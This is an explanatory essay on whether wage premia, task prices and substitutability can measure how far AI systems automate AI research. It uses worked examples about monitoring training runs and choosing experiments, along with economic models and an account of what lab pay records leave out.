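# Wage Premia and Substitutability as Measures of AI Research Automation

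## What AI research consists of, and what wage premia and substitutability mean

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems, which includes developing ideas, writing experiment code, training models and analyzing results. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use their own systems for a growing share of this work, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how large that share is. Economists who study automation in other industries look at wage premia and substitutability. A wage premium is the extra pay that goes with an occupation, skill or task. Substitutability is how readily employers swap one input for another when prices change.

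If AI took over one research task, the change might show up in the pay for that task or in how easily the people who do it could be replaced, but only someone who could observe the task separately would see it. Labs pay salaries to people who do many different tasks, and no published series tracks pay and substitutability for individual AI research tasks. To interpret such a series, one would first need to know what the tasks are and which of several quantities "substitutability" refers to.

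### The research cycle and two example tasks

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They then design experiments, which involves writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Next they run the experiments, which can mean starting a script or spreading a job over many machines and watching it for signs of failure. Finally, they analyse the results, which can suggest the next round of ideas. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and found that their work also includes communicating with colleagues and studying other people's research.

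Two tasks from the cycle will serve as examples throughout. One is monitoring a training run, in which an engineer checks the logs, notices when a machine drops out or the training goes wrong, and gets the run back on course. Owen's interviewees placed this among the easier tasks to automate because it is often repetitive. It is also time-consuming, so automating it could matter a good deal, though a tool might have to be very reliable. Chan and colleagues are a little more cautious about automating it for the largest runs, where engineers rely on rules of thumb and intervene on the fly.

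Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run, because a lab has more ideas than experimental compute (computing power for trial runs and tests) to try them. Owen's interviewees disagreed about whether AI could take over planning and prioritizing experiments. They thought the broader choice of research direction would be harder to automate. That choice takes few hours, but they considered it crucial to a project's productivity. It isn't obviously safe from automation, though. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

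The interviews date from August 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, so the interviews are a better guide to how the work divides than to what AI can do now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, still divides the work into engineering, which includes overseeing a model's training, and research, which consists largely of making decisions.

Monitoring takes many hours. Choosing an experiment takes few, but each choice commits computing power that may cost far more than the time of the person choosing. A measure based on hours would therefore make monitoring look large and choosing experiments look negligible, while a measure based on what each task contributes to results could easily reverse that.

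### Why occupational statistics are too coarse

Research on automation often starts from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks and required skills. Economists have used it to estimate how many workers' jobs language models might affect, and to forecast how AI might affect economic growth.

O*NET OnLine's closest entry to a frontier-lab researcher is *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, which lists 15 tasks. The first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. At least five of the others are management tasks: scheduling work, setting organisational goals, directing departments, staffing and budgets. The list includes neither of the two example tasks. The closest match to watching a training run is "monitor networks to ensure availability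 to system users", and the closest to choosing an experiment is "evaluate project plans and proposals to assess feasibility issues".

The pay data are even coarser, because the database gives only one median wage ($140,910 a year in 2024) and one headcount (40,300) for the whole occupation. If an AI system took over all run monitoring in the country, the 15 task descriptions would remain just as accurate. The median wage might change, but the statistics wouldn't show which task was responsible.

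TaskNet, a Stanford project described in Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, offers some evidence of how much the standard lists miss. Its researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and condensed their accounts into 202 task statements. Of these, 79 had no counterpart in the federal database and 58 refined an existing entry. In a separate set of interviews held back for testing, TaskNet covered 89 percent of the tasks workers reported, compared with 79 percent for the federal list. When the researchers recalculated how exposed the occupations were to AI, some estimates rose and others fell, so a coarse list can make exposure look too high or too low. The standard lists may well miss more of AI research, since the work is new and changes quickly.

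### Epoch AI's task list for AI research

The most detailed public attempt at a finer list is _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_, which Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published with Epoch AI in June 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, labels the post as the view of its three authors and not necessarily its own. Denain, Kwon and Ho were dissatisfied with forecasts of research automation, which extend trends in computing power, or in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, because those are easy to measure. Such trends leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

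Envisioning's _O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) divides AI R&D into six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category has its own inputs and outputs and splits into subcategories, which contain more than sixty tasks in all. "Run", for example, takes in a benchmark with its supporting infrastructure and produces a set of final results. Its three subcategories are monitoring runs, keeping the hardware clusters healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. The first example task therefore has its own subcategory, and choosing an experiment fits most naturally under "Decide".

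Denain, Kwon and Ho compiled the list from existing literature and brainstorming. They split a task if AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They made finer divisions among tasks that call for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about whether AI can do them. They considered organising the list by stage of model development, but tasks such as writing experiment code would then have appeared in several places.

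Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it. The table lists the levels, and its last column illustrates them with the task of monitoring a training run. This example does not come from Epoch.

| Level | Definition | Monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs alone |
| 1, marginal | Occasionally handy for a lookup, brainstorming or polishing text; the work and the person doing it stay the same | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
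| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task in a way that matters; a person drives most of it and reviews all of it | AI summarises the night's logs and the engineer checks every alert |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | AI diagnoses a stalled run and drafts a fix; the engineer decides whether to use it |
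| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | AI watches and repairs the run; the engineer approves its interventions |
| 5, autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement | Nobody is on call |

Denain, Kwon and Ho call the ratings "quite subjective" and suggest that internal benchmarks could improve on them. They also doubt that the list will stay valid. AI systems may not need some of the tasks. For example, a human researcher writes a memo of key findings for colleagues, but AI systems might share information in some other way. New tasks may also appear, and AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list drawn from human workflows would miss. That last possibility is a problem for any task-based measure, including one based on pay, because the price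 of a task that has become irrelevant is a poor guide to how much research AI is doing.

The list does not yet give economists prices, such as what a lab pays to have a run monitored, or quantities, such as hours spent or the number of runs watched. That makes even a simple summary hard to interpret. If 15 of 60 tasks stood at level 4, AI would lead a quarter of the tasks, but those 15 might take up 5 percent of researchers' time or half of it. Averaging the ratings doesn't help, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be as big as the step from 4 to 5. The June ratings are also only a single round. Anthropic has since rated its own work on the same scale, and Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the company's figures for February and August 2026, but these are one company's ratings of itself, and they also lack prices.

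### Wage premium, task price and elasticity

A wage premium is the extra pay a worker gets for an occupation, skill or task, compared with similar workers without it. If engineers who have run large training jobs earn $330,000, and otherwise similar engineers earn $300,000, the premium for that experience is 10 percent. These figures, like the others in this discussion, are invented. It is difficult to establish that the workers are otherwise similar. The engineers who get to run large jobs may be better engineers, in which case part of the 10 percent is pay for ability that would have earned them more anywhere.

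A task price is what the market pays for one unit of a task, such as monitoring one training run from start to finish. It differs from the wage of the person who does the task, because that person also does other things. Suppose an engineer earns 6,000 dollars a week for monitoring four runs and choosing two experiments. If the wage is the sum of what the tasks are worth, then four times the price of monitoring a run plus twice the price of choosing an experiment equals 6,000 dollars. Prices of 1,000 dollars for each task satisfy this, and so do prices of 250 dollars for monitoring and 2,500 dollars for choosing. AI could move the market from the first pair of prices to the second, cutting the price of monitoring by three quarters, without changing the engineer's salary.

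The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly buyers respond to relative prices. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent:

elasticity = (% change in AI work ÷ human work) / (% change in human price ÷ AI price)

If human monitoring becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to AI monitoring, and a lab responds by using 20 percent more AI monitoring per hour of human monitoring, the elasticity of substitution is 20 / 10 = 2. Economists call the inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

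The dividing line is an elasticity of 1 because spending shifts in opposite directions on either side of it. If human work becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to AI and the elasticity is 2, the lab's ratio of AI to human work rises by about 20 percent. Its spending on AI relative to people therefore changes by a factor of 1.20 / 1.10, a rise of about 9 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the input ratio rises by only about 5 percent, so relative spending on AI changes by a factor of 1.05 / 1.10, a fall of between 4 and 5 percent. In that case the lab uses a little less human work but spends a larger share of its budget on it.

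The definition describes a response to prices with technology held fixed, but AI systems keep changing. If a new model costs the same to run but fails half as often, a lab will use more of it even though no listed price has changed. The relevant price is the cost per accepted result, which is the full cost of one usable piece of work, including failed attempts and human checking. A rising share of AI work therefore doesn't by itself show that the elasticity is high or has risen. The AI may have become cheaper per usable result while the lab's willingness to switch stayed the same.

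### Three meanings of substitutability

Writers on AI research use "substitutability" for three relationships, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

Human–AI substitutability is how readily AI work replaces human work in a single task, such as monitoring a run. It can differ for every task on Epoch's list, and it also depends on how the AI is used. Owen's review of the economics literature distinguishes full automation, in which technology replaces labour in a task, from partial automation, which makes the worker more productive and so complements labour. A further form, deskilling, lowers the skill that the task requires. On Epoch's scale, levels 2 and 3 look like partial automation and level 5 is full automation. The same line of AI tools could therefore make an engineer's time more valuable at one stage and replace the engineer at a later one.

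Researcher–compute substitutability concerns the whole process of producing better algorithms. A lab that can't decide between ten versions of an idea can test all ten, using experimental compute in place of judgment. A researcher who can rule out eight of them in advance saves the compute needed to test those eight. This trade-off exists even if no AI system does any research. Company accounts can confuse it with the substitution of AI for human researchers, because AI agents also run on computing power. Research inference compute runs the agents that replace researchers' labour, while experimental compute runs the experiments of both human and AI researchers. A lab whose computing bill doubles may have added the equivalent of many new researchers, or it may have given the same researchers more experiments. Owen's interviews indicate that high compute requirements might hold back agents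 in practice, particularly agents that run their own machine-learning experiments and so need both kinds of compute.

Task complementarity is the degree to which research needs all its tasks done, so that more of one can't make up for too little of another. For example, careful monitoring of an experiment can't make up for choosing the wrong experiment. A bottleneck task is one that people still do and that limits research output once other tasks have become cheap. Two of Owen's interviewees suggested that particularly difficult tasks, such as open-ended improvement of a system's performance, might remain bottlenecks after AI had taken over the easier ones.

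Within the same lab, AI may substitute well for people in a task even if that task substitutes poorly for other tasks and labor substitutes poorly for compute. For example, AI might replace people almost perfectly in monitoring, but additional monitoring might do little to make up for a shortage of good experimental choices. A fixed supply of experimental compute might also limit how many of those choices anyone can test. Someone who measured only how well AI replaces people in monitoring would conclude that automation was nearly complete, although total research output might have barely changed.

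### Tasks that AI could do and tasks that it does

A task is automatable if an AI system could do it to the required standard, and automated if a lab actually uses one to do it. Chan and colleagues propose separate measurements for the two. They treat tests of AI capability as leading indicators of whether AI R&D could be automated. For automation in practice, they propose measures such as how researchers spend their time and how often labs use AI in high-stakes decisions.

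There can be a wide gap between the tasks AI could automate and the tasks it has automated. Owen's interviewees gave a reason unrelated to AI's capability: researchers may need to know their own code closely, and they lose that knowledge if something else writes it. Owen's review also found that economists' predictions, based on patents or on ratings of how automatable tasks are, explained perhaps only 1 to 10 percent of the changes in hiring and wages in earlier waves of automation. Those figures cover whole economies and older technologies, so they may not carry over to a lab that is trying hard to automate its own research. They are still a good reason not to assume that automatable tasks have been automated.

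Pay is attractive as evidence of automation because it responds to what employers do. A lab that no longer needs people to watch its training runs has less reason to pay for that skill, whereas a benchmark score can rise without any lab changing how it works. But pay could change after automation or before it, because salaries adjust slowly and a lab that expects monitoring jobs to disappear may stop hiring for them before any AI system can do the work.

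## What theory predicts for pay when research tasks are automated

Economic theory doesn't predict whether pay will rise or fall when AI takes over part of a job. If AI starts monitoring training runs, the market price of monitoring should fall. The engineers who used to do it could still earn more than before if the rest of their work becomes more valuable, or less if other people can easily do the rest. Pay also changes for reasons unrelated to automation, so neither a rise nor a fall in researchers' pay proves that AI has taken over their tasks.

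### How AI's cost caps the price of a task

A lab that can use an AI system to watch a training run won't pay a person much more than the AI's cost per accepted result. Suppose one attempt at monitoring a run uses $20 of computing power, an engineer spends $30 worth of time checking it, and half of the attempts are good enough. Each usable result then costs (20 + 30) / 0.5 = $100. If the going rate for a person was $1,000 a run, someone who watched four runs a week earned $4,000 for it and could now earn at most $400. (These figures are invented, as are the later ones about runs and experiments.)

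The cap can't fall below the price of the human work the AI still needs. Even if computing were free and every attempt succeeded, the engineer's $30 would remain. Most people paid $400 a week for monitoring would stop if they could earn more elsewhere, so the human price of monitoring would disappear from the records before it reached $100.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, turn this cap into a general formula for wages. All three work at Google DeepMind. In their model, firms combine people with copies of an AI system. Each type of person is in fixed supply, but a firm can rent as many copies as it likes at a constant cost. An extra worker is therefore worth the copies that the firm could do without if it hired her:

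most a firm will pay = cost of one AI copy × (extra output from one more worker ÷ extra output from one more copy)

If an engineer adds three times as much per hour as a copy of the AI, and a copy costs $50 an hour, the firm will pay her up to $150 an hour. Her wage equals that maximum if the firm employs both and can slightly increase or decrease its use of either. Someone with exactly the AI's abilities earns what a copy costs. Other people earn more for each skill in which they are better than the AI and less for each skill in which they are worse. How much an advantage is worth depends on the size and make-up of the firm.

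This means that wages can fall without anyone losing a job. Imas and colleagues illustrate this with an economy of fourteen coders, writers and coordinators. When an AI system about as capable as the average person arrives, copies of it drive down the price of what everyone sells. All fourteen people stay employed, but the coders' and writers' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, where 1 is the cost of running one copy. Imas and colleagues emphasise that these numbers follow from the chosen inputs and are not a forecast.

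The cap may apply to only part of a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) studies how the cost of an AI system rises with the accuracy a task requires. Extra data, training and model size bring diminishing returns, so going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy. Having AI do part of the task and people do the rest is therefore often cheapest. The paper fits its model to 420 computer vision tasks and estimates that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for those tasks, mostly through partial automation. It estimates that this share would rise sharply if many firms could use the same system.

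Computer vision differs greatly from AI research, but missing a failure in a large training run is expensive, so an engineer could well stay on call because the AI is not quite reliable enough to work alone. She would deal only with the alerts the AI couldn't resolve, and an hour of that work might pay more than an hour of reading logs did.

Comparing costs one task at a time can also mislead. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found that AI tends to carry out chains of neighbouring steps, and that a step is more likely to go to AI if AI already does the steps next to it. A lab whose AI launches runs and analyses the results might therefore let it monitor the runs too, even if a person would be slightly cheaper, because handing the work to a person and back adds a cost.

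### A tenfold price cut in a two-task lab

The price of the tasks that people still do depends on how much research needs them. Suppose a lab buys only two things, monitored runs and chosen experiments. Each costs $1,000, and the lab buys ten of each a week, for a total of $20,000. Economists often describe such a lab with a constant-elasticity production function, here with equal weights on monitoring (M) and choosing (C):

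research output = [½ M^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks, not between AI and people within monitoring. If the lab keeps its costs as low as possible, the cost share of each task is proportional to its price raised to the power (1 − σ):

monitoring's share = p_M^(1−σ) / (p_M^(1−σ) + p_C^(1−σ))

When the two prices are equal, monitoring's share is 50 percent for any σ. Suppose AI then cuts the price of monitoring tenfold, to $100, while the price of choosing stays at $1,000. If σ is 0.5, the ratio of monitoring's share to choosing's share is 0.1^0.5, or about 0.32, so monitoring's share falls to 0.32 / 1.32, about 24 percent. If σ is 2, the ratio is 0.1^(−1), or 10, so monitoring's share rises to 10 / 11, about 91 percent.

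| After the price of monitoring falls tenfold | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring's share of spending (50% before) | 24% | 50% | 91% |
| Monitoring bought per chosen experiment | 3.2 times as much | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
| Cost of one unit of research | down 57% | down 68% | down 82% |

The lab's spending is easy to misread on its own. With σ at 0.5, AI does all the monitoring, and each experiment gets over three times as much of it, yet monitoring takes up only 24 percent of the budget. If the price fell tenfold again, to $10, the share would drop to 9 percent, and the lab would seem to be turning away from AI. With σ at 2, spending on AI would suggest that automation was nearly complete, although people still chose every experiment. Knowing the price as well makes it possible to infer σ from the share. For example, a fall from 50 to 24 percent after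 a tenfold price cut implies that σ is 0.5. However, few task prices have been measured.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects economic growth, distinguishes two changes that total spending figures combine. AI can take over a larger share of tasks (the extensive margin) or supply more work on tasks it already does (the intensive margin). In the two-task lab with σ at 0.5, these changes move people's share of spending in opposite directions. Their share falls from 100 to 76 percent when AI takes over monitoring, then rises back towards 100 percent as AI monitoring gets cheaper.

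Now suppose that the available people can make only ten good experiment choices a week, so the lab can no longer buy as many as it wants at $1,000 each. Its budget stays at $20,000. With σ at 0.5, the lab buys 40 monitored runs for $4,000 and spends the other $16,000 on the ten choices, so the price of a choice rises by 60 percent, to $1,600. With σ at 2, it buys 160 monitored runs for $16,000, which leaves $4,000 for the ten choices, and the price of a choice falls by 60 percent, to $400. The same advance in AI can therefore raise or lower pay for choosing experiments, depending on σ.

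When σ is 2, a bigger budget can reverse the fall in the price of choosing experiments. The lab would have to spend five and a half times as much to bring the price back to $1,000, which a company that is growing fast enough might do. When σ is 0.5, the price rises, but it would fall to about $730 if the engineers who used to monitor runs learned to choose experiments and supplied another ten choices a week. Epoch AI's model includes both the extreme where displaced workers move smoothly into the remaining tasks and the one where they leave the labour force for good. Engineers who are good at keeping runs going may not have the judgment to decide which runs are worth starting, and a lab's pay records would look very different depending on whether they do.

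### Losing the simple tasks or the expert ones

Barriers to entry are also central to *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), which treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks that every worker in it must be able to do. Tasks differ in how much expertise they require, and someone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, but not the other way round. Expertise earns a premium and keeps people who lack it out of the occupation.

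If a machine takes over an occupation's simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average. Fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises and employment shrinks relative to other occupations. If the machine takes over the expert tasks, people with less expertise can enter, so pay falls and employment grows. Pay and employment move in opposite directions in both cases, whereas an ordinary drop in demand would tend to lower both.

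Autor and Thompson's leading example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work was taken over by computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mainly basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their average real wage rose 39 percent, from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert work, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their average real wage fell 13 percent, from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

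To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson used data on wages and employment in 303 US occupations in 1980 and 2018. They identified the tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 with those in O*NET in 2018. Because descriptions of the same task rarely match word for word after forty years, they converted each description into a numerical representation of its meaning and measured the distances between these representations. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words that belong mostly to one field, such as engineering or plumbing.

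Relative pay fell in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained simple ones, and rose in those that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones. Employment moved in the opposite direction. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew in both pay and employment, while those that lost tasks lost employment but not pay. Autor and Thompson also predicted how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Wages followed the prediction, with the same slope for occupations predicted to gain expertise as for those predicted to lose it.

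These patterns across occupations cover four decades, during which many other things affected clerks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each became so productive that firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted. They exclude this from their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to price. The evidence for the direction of the effects is fairly good, but we can infer little from their sizes about a lab where tasks might change within months.

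The direction of the pay change also depends on whose job it is. A senior researcher may both read logs and decide what to run next, and monitoring is the simpler part of her job. For a junior engineer who keeps runs going, diagnosing a stalled run may be the task that takes the most expertise. An AI system that took over monitoring could therefore raise the senior researcher's pay and lower the junior engineer's. If AI became good at choosing experiments instead, less experienced people could do the senior researcher's job. Her pay would fall even as more people were hired to do the remaining tasks, so someone who looked only at headcount would think the profession was thriving.

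This assumes that the tasks stay in one bundle. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* calls bookkeeping a weak bundle, and notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a 6 percent fall in such clerical jobs over a decade. An accountant's job is a strong bundle, because the person who interprets the tax law for a client also signs the audit and bears the legal risk. It isn't clear whether a research job is more like bookkeeping or accounting. A separate night team could probably watch many runs, but if researchers need to know their own code closely, as Owen's interviewees suggested, they would lose some of that knowledge by handing off the monitoring.

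### What people do with the time AI frees

An engineer who no longer watches runs has more time for other tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, January 2026) models this effect. The name refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the Challenger space shuttle. In the model, the value of a job's output is the product of the quality of all its tasks, so one badly done task reduces the value of the rest. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks that machines don't do.

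Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* shows how automating one task can raise a worker's output. In a job with two tasks, a researcher might spend 20 hours on monitoring and 20 on choosing, and do each at a quality of 1. Her output is the product of the two qualities, 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over the monitoring, she can spend all 40 hours on choosing, which in this model doubles the quality of her choices. Output then rises whenever the AI's monitoring quality is above 0.5. At a quality of 0.8, for example, output is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. An AI system that is clearly worse than she is at monitoring can therefore still make her more productive, and typically raise her pay.

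This result depends on quality growing in proportion to time. That is doubtful for choosing experiments, because thinking about a decision for twice as long rarely makes it twice as good. If quality grew only with the square root of time, doubling her time would improve her choices by a factor of 1.41, and the AI would need a monitoring quality above 0.71 for output to rise. If extra time added nothing, the AI would have to match her at monitoring.

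The assumption that the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others is easier to defend for research, since a badly monitored run can ruin a well-chosen experiment. But it makes pay harder to interpret, because the benefit of automating one task then depends on how many others AI already does. Imas gives the example of a task that would cost $10 million to automate. If nineteen other tasks in the job still need a person, the firm has to keep the worker anyway. If it is the last one, the firm saves the whole salary and has a much stronger reason to invest. A researcher's pay might therefore keep rising until shortly before the lab automates the rest of her job.

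We also can't infer from higher pay per person how many people the lab will want. Imas points out that when workers become more productive and the product gets cheaper, employment grows only if buyers then want much more of it. Labs may want much more research at a lower price, but they'd need the compute to carry it out.

### When AI reaches the last bottleneck

In the two-task lab, with σ at 0.5 and a fixed supply of good choices, the price of choosing an experiment rose from $1,000 to $1,600 after AI took over monitoring. Suppose AI can now choose experiments too, but at $2,000 for each choice the lab accepts. The price stays at $1,600 because people are cheaper. When AI's cost falls to $1,000, the price people can charge also falls to $1,000, and when AI's cost falls to $100, so does that price. Someone who compared pay at the start with pay when AI's cost had reached $1,000 would find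 no change, even though AI had gone from doing none of the work to being able to do all of it at the going rate.

Korinek and Suh describe a similar path for a whole economy in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Automation starts with the simplest tasks and moves to more complex ones. Wages depend on whether automation, which crowds people into fewer tasks, outpaces the accumulation of capital, which makes those tasks more valuable. The key assumption is whether there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do. If there is, wages collapse once machines reach it and may start falling earlier. Wages can keep rising if there is always enough more complex work. Imas and colleagues find the same rise and fall in wages in their model when AI improves only at individual tasks, because productivity gains outweigh displacement at first but not later.

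Labour's share of output may give an earlier warning than the wage. In the model of *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), either labour or capital does each task. As capital takes over more tasks, labour's share falls steadily, but the wage rises until the loss of tasks outweighs the gain in productivity. Labour's share is a less reliable guide when AI also keeps getting cheaper at tasks it already does, as in the two-task lab.

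Labour income need not collapse as the set of human tasks shrinks. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models labour income close to full automation as depending on the range of tasks that still need people, multiplied by how productive AI and the rest of the economy make those people. Income collapses only if the range shrinks faster than productivity grows. If AI automated half of the remaining research tasks and the other half became three times as valuable, researchers as a group would earn more.

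Kording and Marinescu (2025), in the Brookings working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, assume instead that AI can expand at the speed of computing while physical capital and labour can't. They divide the economy into intelligence tasks and physical tasks. Automation reaches the intelligence tasks first and pushes people towards physical work. According to the summary in Stull (2025), *How might AI shape the future of work?*, wages may rise at first and fall later as automation spreads, but once it is widespread, further growth in AI raises them again. This prediction is about wages in general, so AI researchers could lose their premium permanently even if the average worker's pay recovered.

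### How well AI labs fit the theory

Most of these models assume that many employers compete for workers and take wages as given. But only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, and they compete for many of the same people. A researcher's pay can then lie anywhere between what her next-best employer would offer and what she is worth to her lab, depending on bargaining. If two labs start a bidding war, pay can jump without any change in what AI can do.

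Bargaining can also lower pay without automation. Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, modelled an economy in which the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining position and holds down wages, even if no firm carries it out. A lab could make this threat more credibly than most employers because it builds the systems itself, but it may badly need the goodwill of the few people who know how to build them.

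Pay in shares causes a different problem. In the theory, a wage reflects what a worker adds now, but the value of a share depends on what investors expect of the company. Suppose an engineer receives $300,000 a year in salary and $100,000 in shares, valued on the day of the grant. If the share price triples before she can sell, her pay for the year rises 50 percent, to $600,000, whether AI has taken over all of her tasks or none. Successful automation might cause the rise, because investors would expect higher profits from a lab that needed fewer researchers. The value of new grants on the day the company makes them is a better guide to what it thinks researchers are worth, although any bidding war would affect that value too.

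Researchers also care about what their work involves. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) considers workers who find their work less meaningful after a public demonstration that a machine can do it. If wages adjust fully, their pay rises to compensate. A separate model in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that two jobs with the same payroll cost and the same automated tasks can differ in hours and in the mix of work. Payroll alone wouldn't show whether a researcher spent the time freed from monitoring on choosing experiments or worked fewer hours.

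Scarce compute probably matters most, because the cap depends on a fixed price for AI, and scarcity can raise that price. Imas and colleagues assume that firms can run any number of copies at the same cost. A lab that is short of chips has to take them from experiments or paying customers, so the true cost of an AI monitor is the value of what those chips would otherwise have produced. If the $20 of compute in each monitoring attempt could have done $200 worth of other work, the cost per accepted result rises from $100 to (200 + 30) / 0.5 = $460. The most that a person can earn for monitoring therefore more than quadruples, although the AI system is the same.

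When compute is short, choosing experiments well is worth more, because a wasted experiment uses up a scarcer resource, but additional ideas for experiments are worth less, because the lab can't test them. If AI agents produce plenty of decent ideas and the lab can test only a few, much of the gain from automating research will go to whoever owns the chips. How much depends on how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other, which economists have tried to estimate from companies' spending. Kording and Marinescu's contrast between fast and slow inputs applies fairly well here, because a lab with enough chips can start a thousand more research agents in an afternoon but can't build a data centre for them that quickly.

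### The signs to look for

If AI takes over monitoring, the price of monitoring a run should fall towards AI's cost per accepted result, people should spend fewer hours on it, and the lab should buy more of it. Total spending on monitoring could rise or fall, depending on σ. The salaries of the engineers who used to do it could also rise or fall, depending on what else those engineers do.

As long as choosing experiments remains a bottleneck task, its price should rise if research needs both tasks, few other people can learn to choose well, and the lab's budget isn't shrinking. If any of these conditions fails, the price can fall instead. In the two-task lab, the same improvement in AI led to a price of $1,600, $730 or $400.

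The price of monitoring relative to choosing fell in all three cases, from 1 to between a sixteenth and a quarter, even though pay for choosing went both up and down. A bidding war that raised the price of everything researchers do wouldn't produce that pattern. But the ratio returns to 1 once AI can also choose an experiment for $100, so it can't distinguish a lab where AI does both tasks from one where people do. Telling them apart requires the price level, which is $100 per task in the first lab and $1,000 in the second.

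## Pay and employment records of AI researchers and engineers

Public records list salaries rather than the prices of individual tasks, and they usually leave out the shares that frontier labs give their staff. Data on office work in general are much better. A large US payroll study found that employment of young people has fallen behind in the jobs most exposed to AI, while base pay has hardly changed. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

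### What records of lab pay leave out

An outsider can piece together part of what labs pay from several kinds of record, each with its own gaps.

| Record | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Total staff costs, often with a headcount and the cost of share awards | Any split by role, so researchers and salespeople enter the same average |
| US visa wage filings | The salary offered to a foreign worker, with a job title and a place | Shares, bonuses and everyone who doesn't need a visa |
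| Posted salary ranges | The lowest and highest base salary for an open job | Shares, where in the range the new hire ends up, and jobs filled without an advertisement |
| Press reports of share awards | The size of particular grants | Ordinary grants, which rarely make the news, and often the conditions attached |

The missing shares matter most. Suppose a lab pays new engineers $300,000 in salary and $150,000 in shares each year. (The figures in this and later examples about labs and engineers are invented.) If the lab triples its share awards to outbid competitors, total pay rises by 67 percent, to $750,000. If it halves them because AI has taken over part of the job, total pay falls by 17 percent, to $375,000. The visa filings and posted ranges would be the same in both cases.

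Company accounts can include share awards, but accountants usually spread the cost of a grant over the years in which the employee earns it. A lab's staff costs in a given year therefore partly reflect offers it made several years earlier.

### AI skills in job advertisements

Job advertisements are more up to date. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that 5.7 percent of US postings in May 2026 contained AI-related language such as "machine learning", more than triple the share three years earlier.

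To estimate a premium for AI skills, an analyst compares the pay in advertisements that mention them with the pay in similar advertisements that don't. The premium becomes hard to track over time as more advertisements mention AI. In a set of 100 advertisements, for example, two might be for machine-learning engineers at $200,000 and the rest for other jobs at $100,000. If only the first two mention AI, the premium is 100 percent. If four of the others start to mention AI as well, the average pay in advertisements that mention it drops to $133,000 and the premium drops to 33 percent, even though no job pays less than before.

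Job advertisements also mix jobs building AI systems with jobs that only involve using them. Some are for jobs that employers have little intention of filling, and employers may post more of these when AI can write the advertisements.

Some studies have looked more directly for effects of AI on advertised pay. Steele and Cruz describe one by Klein Teeselink and Carey, which used job postings from 39 countries. In the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, wages were slightly higher in jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed to AI. Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise predicts an effect in this direction. Steele and Cruz also found that, among jobs where Anthropic's Claude is heavily used, those where it complements human work pay modestly more than those where it replaces human work. But this compares different jobs at one time, and the better-paid ones may always have involved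 work that is harder to delegate to AI.

### Why lab pay can rise without automation

A few very large offers can distort average pay in a small profession. If a lab employs 100 researchers at $500,000 each and hires one more for $50 million, average pay nearly doubles, to about $990,000, while the median stays at $500,000. The lab may just have outbid a rival for someone who knows how to do something the rival is struggling with. Median pay over time would be less sensitive to such hires, although competition for stars can also raise offers to lower-paid researchers.

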